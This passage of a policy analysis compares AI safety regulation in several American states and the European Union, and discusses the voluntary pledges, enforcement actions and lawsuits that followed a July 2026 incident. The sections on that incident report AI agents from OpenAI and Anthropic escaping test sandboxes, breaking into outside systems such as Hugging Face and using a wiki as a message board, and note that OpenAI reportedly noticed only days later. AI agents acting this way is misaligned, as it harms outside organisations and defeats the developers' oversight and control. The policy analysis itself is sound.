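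New York's bill also originally required an outside audit. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says legislators quietly dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. Illinois faced strong lobbying too, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join it. That may have helped, since it is harder to argue that a duty is unworkable when two of the main companies subject to it do not object.

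The Illinois audit is also fairly modest. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and model reports, but does not have to judge whether the models are safe. The auditor also explains any important departures and recommends corrections. It must understand frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer and receive the same pay whatever it finds. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

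This fills a gap in California's law, but the developer still hires the auditor. Facebook's outside assessors approved its privacy programme despite the Cambridge Analytica affair, so formal independence may not be enough. An auditor who looks only at procedures can also fail to notice that a procedure was useless from the start.

Illinois created a legal demand for a kind of auditor that hardly exists, and gave developers about eighteen months to find one. Company frameworks had provided for little independent oversight, so the state was not codifying a settled norm. If the requirement works, the law will have helped create a profession, as German law did with data protection officers.

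California may be taking another approach. It enacted SB 813 in 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The bill began as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteered.

### Whether bills pass because they resemble industry practice

CSIS compared six state bills with the European code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a legislative proposal from Anthropic. All nine texts contain the same four duties: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The bills that became law stayed close to industry practice, and the newer bills omit SB 1047's shutdown rule.

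This pattern fits the help version of the norms-first view. But companies also fight hardest against duties they have not already accepted, so the pattern may reflect what they would tolerate as much as what had been shown to work. A legislature could have tested the shutdown rule or the audit by enacting it, but most states never did.

Academics, campaigners and government helped shape the common model alongside companies. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same few companies, academics and campaigners took part everywhere. Bengio backed SB 1047 and then helped to lead the work on Europe's code, while Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and the California report. The computing threshold in the state laws, one of the most important definitions, came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

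The sample is also very small. SB 1047 passed both houses of California's legislature, and one governor's veto stopped it. Illinois then enacted a duty that few companies had adopted, so a bill can go somewhat beyond industry practice and still become law.

### Evidence for later laws, or promises that mean little

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, the choice between legislating on thin evidence and waiting too long. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Later laws can draw on what officials learn. Singer and colleagues also want California to build up independent evaluation, make sure officials hear enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully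 automates AI research.

Some of the people behind this defence know the subject well but have a stake in the approach. Singer also worked on the California report that proposed it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead that report, contributed to this one and has since joined Anthropic. One of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI, and another contributor works at the California office that receives the incident reports.

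Some people who are usually wary of regulation also support this kind of law. In *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but a poor model for a federal law. It objects mainly that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and it could drop a better promise by publishing a new policy. SB 53 also does not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. A Stanford Law School analysis, *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026),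 similarly concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions". Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

Both sides want disclosure and outside checks, and both expect stronger laws later. They differ mainly on whether anyone knows enough to write a minimum standard now. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting a federal agency build standards from the best commitments companies have already made. The standards would then come from voluntary practice, as supporters of putting norms first would like, but companies would no longer decide which of their promises are compulsory.

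The group also complains that SB 53 gives nobody the power to respond to an emergency. Events in June 2026 partly support this. The federal government used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Officials could evidently act without a frontier AI statute, but they used powers meant for other purposes, without published criteria that a developer could prepare for.

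If SB 53 is meant to gather evidence, the Hugging Face break-in is more worrying than the law's small fines. Autonomous agents attacked another company, and the state decided that the law did not require a report, even though legislators would want to learn from such an event. Broader reporting rules would fix this without requiring agreement on what counts as a safe model. The value of learning from disclosure therefore supports passing a law like SB 53 early, but with broader definitions.

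### Colorado's early law

Colorado legislated before most companies had settled practices that the law could copy. Its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, focused on systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan, rather than on frontier models. The Act called for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which would have been new to many of the businesses it covered.

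Polis invited legislators to revise the Act when he signed it, according to LexBlog. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued, arguing that designing and training an AI model is expression protected by the First Amendment. The US Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement, with the Colorado attorney general's agreement, because legislators were already rewriting the law.

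Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, so the original never took effect. The new law covers transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when a tool materially influences an important decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It does not require impact assessments or risk-management programmes, according to a comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and he must write detailed rules before it starts on 1 January 2027. He scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October. Mills reported that month that enforcement was still suspended because of xAI's suit.

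Supporters of putting norms first can fairly cite this case, because legislators required complicated procedures, industry objected, and even the governor who signed the Act had doubts about it. But politics may have defeated the Act more than bad timing did. xAI's free speech argument would apply equally to a law that codified decades of good practice. The Trump administration also opposes state AI laws in general, and in December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court.

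Nobody can know whether companies would have coped with the Act, because they never had to comply with it. The early law did not lock in a mistake, since Colorado replaced it in two years, but opponents of regulation may have gained more from the change than the people the Act was meant to protect.

### What the states codified

Most leading American developers were already publishing frameworks when California acted, and the three frontier laws codified that practice. They did not codify a norm about when a model is too dangerous to release. No state adopted a particular capability threshold, test or safeguard from the frameworks, and choosing one would have been hard while companies disagreed about them.

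The laws also added duties that were not yet common voluntary practice. Few companies had been sending a state office regular reports on their internal models, and no company can give its own employees full legal protection from retaliation.

Making frameworks binding could eventually help norms settle. Every large developer will have to cover similar topics, and because New York requires more detail, the frameworks will be easier to compare. But a company that faces fines for breaking specific promises may prefer vague ones, and a routine it wrote for itself may become the legal standard of care, as happened with employers' complaint procedures. Successive versions of the frameworks will show which effect is stronger.

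| | The three frontier laws | Colorado's AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Did norms exist before the law? | Yes, for publishing frameworks and testing for a few dangers | Few that were specific to AI |
| Were the norms settled? | Publishing nearly was, among leading American developers, but the contents of frameworks were not | No |
| What brought the law about? | The veto of a stricter bill, expert advice, and companies' willingness to accept disclosure | Worry about discrimination by automated systems |
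| Did the law work? | Too early to tell about harm or compliance. Durability is uncertain because the White House wants a federal law that overrides state ones | No, since legislators replaced it before it took effect |

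## The European Union: a law first, then a code to fill it in

The European Union legislated in roughly the opposite order from California. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, only Anthropic had published a safety framework. The negotiators wrote general duties for developers of the most capable models and left the practical steps to a code of practice that experts would draft later. The experts finished about ten weeks late, but the duties took effect on schedule.

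The Act also covers AI that helps decide things like who gets a job or a loan. For these uses, legislators relied on technical standards to supply the detail, and the standards were so late that in 2026 legislators postponed some duties by 16 months. This is the best recent evidence for the norms-first view, though a lack of agreed practice was only one cause of the delay.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

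The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, with almost no requirements for spam filters and many for software that screens job applicants. It had no rules for a single model that people could put to thousands of uses, so the European Parliament and the member states had to add some during negotiations.

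In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that those rules take the form of "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. This was close to the norms-first view. The final text made the duties binding, but it kept part of the idea by letting developers use a code to show that they comply.

### What the Act requires of the most capable models

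The strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law firm Steptoe explains that the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, and that the Commission can designate other models too. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the official wording of four duties for their developers, who have to:

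- test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which include deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it;
- report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

The law required developers to use standardised tests when standardised testing hardly existed. Legislators therefore let developers rely on an approved code of practice until a European standard appears. Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar order, starting with principles and adding detailed rules later. European privacy law had developed in a similar way.

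### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, began drafting the code in September 2024. It appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, among them Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, one of Schuett's co-authors. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments took part over three drafts. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts, and campaign groups complained that this gave the regulated companies an advantage.

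The final text appeared on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for those with systemic risk.

Much of the safety chapter resembles what companies were already doing. A developer must write a safety framework, define levels of risk, test its models against them, protect the weights and report on each new model. Lily Stelling and other researchers compared the third draft with developers' public documents and found similar language from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. The Act came before the norms, but the Code came after some of them. Its drafters could draw on nearly two years of trials, and would probably have written a worse code in 2023.

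The Code also has requirements that few companies had accepted. METR describes several:

- Independent evaluators should test each new frontier model, and a developer's most capable models at least every six months. The recommended access is at least 20 business days. A developer can skip this for a new model that it can show is about as safe as an earlier one.
- The developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two.
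- It must assess the risk that its model could manipulate people harmfully, as well as risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Before it puts a model on the European market, it must send the AI Office a report justifying its view that the risks are acceptable.

The rule on evaluators is more demanding than the Illinois audit, because an evaluator tests the model itself.

### What happens to a company that does not sign

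OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had all signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral had published no safety framework, but the Code obliges it to write one for any model with systemic risk. Outsiders may never see that framework, because signatories have to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the duties in Article 55. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". For example, it could present its own framework and test results and explain why they protect the public as well as the Code's measures would. The Commission has warned such companies to expect more requests for information.

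The Code is therefore voluntary in a narrower sense than the White House or Seoul commitments. A company that did not make those commitments had promised nothing, whereas Meta, which did not sign the Code, must still obey the law and has given up only a convenient way of proving that it does.

### One duty, from the Act to a company's framework

Article 55 of the Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". A company could satisfy a lenient reader of that phrase with a short memo. The Code divides the work into steps:

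1. The developer identifies the risks, starting with the four named ones and looking for others.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm is.
3. It defines measurable levels of risk in advance, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and explains which levels are acceptable and what safety margin it has left.
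4. It continues with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.
5. It reports its reasoning and results to the AI Office.

Google DeepMind's public framework gives an example of this for manipulation. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company reviews a safety case before releasing any model that reaches this threshold.

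This is much more specific than the Act, though Google still decides what counts as "substantially" and "severe". The change came two months after the Code, which Google had signed, but Google said the threshold built on its own research, so the Code may not have been the reason. OpenAI had done the opposite that April, when it removed persuasion from its framework and left it to its usage rules. Leading developers evidently did not share a norm on manipulation. Every signatory of the Code now has to assess manipulation for models with systemic risk, whatever its public framework covers.

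The fourth step matters most for the promise to pause. When Anthropic dropped its own promise in February 2026, it remained a signatory of a code that bars it from proceeding with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. Anthropic still chooses the criteria and judges whether a model meets them. But the AI Office can dispute both, whereas California's attorney general has to accept whatever standard a developer writes into its framework.

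### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

For the first year the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for a misleading answer to a formal request. Before it orders anything, the Commission normally holds talks in which the developer may offer commitments, and it can then make those commitments binding on that developer.

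The Office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 outside experts advises it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mätzler describes the supervision before then as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Compliance with one of the Act's simpler requirements was poor. Many developers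 had published only a thin summary of their training data or none at all, although the duty to publish one had applied to new models for a year.

A harder test came in the summer, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

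Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both companies were running tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, which would have little effect if development were always exempt. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the Act covers a model's whole life (Reuters, in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026)).

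A supporter of putting norms first could blame this ambiguity on haste, since a legislator writing in 2026 would know that a test can harm outsiders. But that legislator would have learned this from the accidents, and might not have learned it by waiting for developers to agree on good practice.

There is little evidence so far that enforcement has changed how companies behave. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Act may well be why. But Cornelißen notes reports that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly, and the Commission would not say when the report arrived. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company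 blog post.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessments and security since the incidents. It also summarises an open letter from researchers, campaigners and members of the European Parliament, who point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. By early December, the Commission had announced no finding, order or fine against a developer of general-purpose models.

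### The standards that did not arrive

The Act's other half covers "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, education, public benefits, policing and border control, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to manage the software's risks, use suitable data, make sure people can oversee it, and make it appropriately accurate.

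The Act does not define that level. Legislators left it to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to have met the legal duties it covers. A company can comply without one, but must then work out for itself what the law requires.

| Date | What happened, or is due to happen |
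|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, while legislators are still negotiating the Act |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes |
| August 2025 | An extended deadline passes too |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the duties for uses such as hiring |
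| End of 2026 | The standards bodies' revised target for the main standards |
| 2 December 2027 | New start of the duties for uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | New start of the duties for AI inside regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The standards bodies' revised target was therefore about 20 months after the first deadline. Even that target relied on their October 2025 decision to let some drafts skip the final vote if the public consultation went well.

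According to the trade association Leaseurope, the Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Their amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), took effect six days before the duties were originally due to apply.

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

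The official explanation is that the standards were not ready. The amending law's preamble, in a text from the Council of the EU, cites their "delayed preparation", which does not explain why they were late.

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* traces the problem to a gap between two groups of experts. Engineers in AI safety think about how systems fail and how to test them, while lawyers think about who is responsible and what rights a person has to challenge a decision. Few people know both fields well. The Act requires human oversight in one article and accuracy in the next, for example, but the most accurate system may be one that people cannot effectively oversee. Somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and neither testing the system nor reading the Act will settle that.

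This is evidence that professional agreement was missing, and that its absence made the law hard to apply. An international standard for managing AI within an organisation had existed since December 2023, but it was designed mainly to help organisations meet their own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect the people a system affects, such as applicants the software rejects. The profession had settled some of its practices, but these did not establish how to meet the Act's requirements.

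The process would probably have been late anyway. CEN and CENELEC work by consensus among national bodies and depend on experts they do not pay. A European standard often takes about three years, and the Commission initially allowed less than two. Committees also had to start before the Act's wording was final. Just Security also mentions limited funding and companies on the committees that have an interest in keeping standards loose.

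Standards were missing, and most member states were also late in naming a contact point for supervision. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office it would be, according to 高. More agreement among engineers would not have made governments appoint their regulators faster.

Political pressure clearly affected the outcome, too. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Trump administration was attacking European technology rules at the same time. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reported that Virkkunen still opposed a delay that September but stressed that the standards had to be ready. The Commission proposed a delay two months later.

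But politics alone does not explain why only half the Act was delayed. The companies had also wanted relief for general-purpose models, yet those duties started on time. One difference is that the Code was ready by then and the standards were not. The people drafting the Code could adapt existing company frameworks, while those writing standards for hiring or border control had much less to adapt. This is a good argument for the help version of the norms-first view.

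The comparison has some weaknesses. Thirteen appointed experts could settle a dispute that a consensus committee might discuss for months. The Code's safety chapter also applies to perhaps a dozen developers, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses that their governments want to please. If the Commission had appointed a small group to write provisional rules for high-risk systems, Europe might have had usable guidance in 2026 even if professionals had agreed no more than they did.

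The Just Security essay gives a similar American example. Employers had to obey the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for years before federal agencies issued a detailed method in 1978 for judging whether a hiring test was fair, including how to compare pass rates between groups. It is easier for a law to work without such detail if courts judge a company after someone complains. The AI Act requires companies to assess their systems before selling them, so it needs the details sooner.

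The essay mainly warns that companies' own standards may fill the gap in the meantime. Companies still have to decide what accuracy or oversight means for their products, and they write the answers down. When the first disputes reach regulators and courts, those documents may be the only detailed standard available. Lauren Edelman found the same pattern in American employers' complaint procedures. Waiting may therefore produce norms that the regulated companies wrote for themselves and nobody outside tested.

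Waiting also leaves the people concerned at risk. The essay gives the example of the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. The authority had no outside benchmark for an acceptable error rate. Until December 2027, a family in that position must rely on data protection and discrimination law, which already existed at the time of the Dutch scandal.

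The delay supports the harm version less clearly than that example might suggest, because starting the duties in August 2026 without standards or regulators might have produced paperwork and few better decisions. It does not establish the necessity version either. Legislators kept the duties and moved the dates within eight months of the Commission's proposal. Nobody will be able to judge before 2028 whether the law can work.

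| | The most capable general-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Did norms exist before the law? | Barely. Only Anthropic had published a framework when negotiators agreed on the duties, but several companies had by the time experts wrote the Code | Some, mainly on how an organisation manages AI |
| Were the norms settled? | No. By 2025 leading developers agreed on the outline of a framework, but not on thresholds or outside evaluators | No, especially on how to weigh accuracy against oversight and rights |
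| What brought the law about? | The spread of ChatGPT while legislators were negotiating a law on other kinds of AI | The Commission's plan of 2021 to regulate AI according to the risk of each use |
| Did the law work? | Compliance is mixed, since most leading developers signed the Code but many neglected the training-data summary. The effect on harm is unknown. The duties survived the 2026 amendments, which is a modest sign of durability | Too early to tell, because the main duties have not started. Legislators have already postponed them once |

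## After the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: a new pledge and lawsuits

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In response, the White House and six companies wrote a new voluntary pledge, and private plaintiffs and the state of California sued OpenAI, mostly under general laws not written for AI.

The pledge created no legal duties, but the lawsuits could, because a judge can order a company to change its practices without waiting for legislators to act or the industry to agree. No court had ruled on either suit by early December.

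### What happened in July

The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. The agents ran on experimental models in a sandbox, a test environment that should have kept them away from other people's systems. According to the state, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

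Other developers had similar accidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Safety frameworks rely on tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, but in these cases the tests caused the harm.

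### The June testing order and the stalemate in Congress

The federal government already had a voluntary scheme for reviewing unreleased models, under Executive Order 14409 from June 2026. The order carries no penalty, but developers had some reason to cooperate because officials used export controls against some of Anthropic's models that month.

Even full compliance would probably not have prevented the break-in, because the review happens shortly before a developer shares a model with its partners. OpenAI's agents were running on experimental versions inside the company.

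Congress passed nothing in response. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes Congress as at an impasse and the president as still opposed to a federal statute. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House AI task force report, and that consensus was "elusive". This is a familiar argument against early law, and lawmakers could repeat it indefinitely. If AI keeps changing this fast, proposals from 2027 will be out of date by 2029.

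The politics may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. In early December Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, asked for immediate legislation and a standalone AI regulator, days after Anthropic and OpenAI published their ideas about regulation.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

President Trump signed the two-page Joint Commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign.

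The document starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then sets out four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These internal controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
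2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the text, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". An official document thus put norms first and law possibly later. The companies that signed in 2023 had likewise said their promises would last until regulation addressed the same issues, and three years later the federal government was still collecting pledges.

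An auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" compares them with the company's own intentions, so a company that intended very little will pass. None of the four layers includes a capability threshold, a condition for holding back a model or a duty to publish the auditor's findings.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also compared it to a constitution. But the White House announced no way to enforce the agreement, and Mascellino notes that it contains no new regulatory requirements.

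### A task force and a timetable

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that a White House task force on AI had adopted its charter by mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This instruction goes further than SB 53 in one respect, since California had decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's threshold for mandatory reporting. But California can fine developers who violate SB 53, while Congress has given the task force no AI statute to enforce.

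In December the companies agreed to dates for the pledge. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

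The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the companies' deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan's description of the pledges as voluntary seems more accurate.

### Whether the pledge is worth having

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

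The pledge has much in its favor. Six companies accepted it ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, faster than almost any legislature could have acted. Because they moved together, a company that pays for an auditor should not fall behind the other five. The pledge also adds outside audits, which the companies' safety frameworks largely lacked. If auditors start work in 2027, Illinois can learn from their mistakes before its own audit requirement begins in 2028. Under the help version of the norms-first view, this is how norms are useful.

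However, Illinois had enacted that requirement in July, so the developers it covers were promising in September to hire an auditor they would soon need anyway. The pledge may bring the audits forward, but it is weak evidence that companies would have accepted them without a law.

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the whole approach. In remarks that Duball quotes, Pascal argues that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

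Evidence from earlier schemes supports some of this criticism. Short and Toffel found that American factories were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators inspected them closely, and AI companies have no resident federal inspectors like those at nuclear reactors. Political interests are another concern. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that the donation affected the accord, but if only the president can hold companies to a pledge, its force depends on how he feels about them.

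Zuckerberg told reporters that the pledge was "a start". Whether it is will depend mostly on how much the auditors are allowed to see and whether anyone outside the companies learns what they find.

### The Dumfries House Principles

A second set of promises came from Britain. King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and about two months of negotiation followed. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British-American relations.

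According to LaCasse's summary of the principles, developers will make their models "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control. Other principles concern prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

These principles are much too general to count as a settled norm. An engineer setting up a test cannot learn from them whether to give an agent internet access or how many people should be watching. The early medical codes had the same weakness, since doctors could sincerely endorse them and still disagree about particular experiments.

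### How custom enters negligence law

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. An industry's customary practice is strong evidence of what was reasonable, but it usually isn't conclusive.

The standard example is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York, and two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time.

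The court still held the owner of the tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable. Only one tug company seems to have supplied radios as a general practice, but Hand found this enough to show that the others had been too slack.

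A court ruling counts as binding law, so *The T.J. Hooper* is an example of law without a settled norm. Hand needed evidence that the precaution worked and was affordable, which he could get from a few careful owners without the industry agreeing. But we can learn little from one ruling about whether barges became safer, so on its own it is not strong evidence against the necessity version.

In medicine, by contrast, a patient suing for malpractice has normally had to have another doctor testify that the treatment fell below what competent doctors customarily do. Courts defer to medical custom because they doubt that jurors can judge medical decisions, and because doctors' training and licences give some assurance that the custom is sensible.

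Even in medicine, the deference has limits. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her eye doctors had not tested her for it earlier because the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The supreme court of Washington state found the doctors negligent anyway, since the test was cheap and harmless and could have saved her sight. The decision was controversial, and most courts did not follow it.

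American courts have generally been reluctant to treat software developers as professionals who can set their own standard, so an AI company would probably face the same rule as the tug owner. It could cite industry practice in its defence, but a court could decide that the whole industry had been careless.

### How a promise becomes a legal risk

A company can also be held liable for its own statements, even if no industry norm exists. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove deception, the attorney general has to show that a statement was likely to mislead the public, but does not have to find a customer who believed it and lost money. The court can compare the company's statements with its conduct, much as the Federal Trade Commission did with website privacy policies.

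The Joint Commitment could acquire some legal force through laws against deception. If a signatory announced that an independent auditor was checking its safety controls when the auditor had seen only a slide presentation, a prosecutor could argue that the announcement misled the public. A deception claim would be much harder to make if the company openly said that it had changed its mind about hiring an auditor, because failing to keep a promise does not by itself prove that the promise was deceptive when the company made it.

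So this area of law is better at keeping companies honest about their safety work than at making them do that work. It may also encourage them to promise less, as it did with early privacy policies.

### The suits against OpenAI

The earlier of the two suits is a class action, in which some people sue on behalf of a larger group with similar claims. The law firm Gerstein Harrow and a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed it in state court in San Francisco by the end of September.

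According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that the break-in violated California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, an anti-hacking law. They also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own. Another California law, AB 316, addresses that defense more directly. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

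The plaintiffs could still lose under those laws. The anti-hacking law applies to people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission, and it is hard to say what OpenAI knew if its staff did not notice the attack. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the break-in caused them damage or loss.

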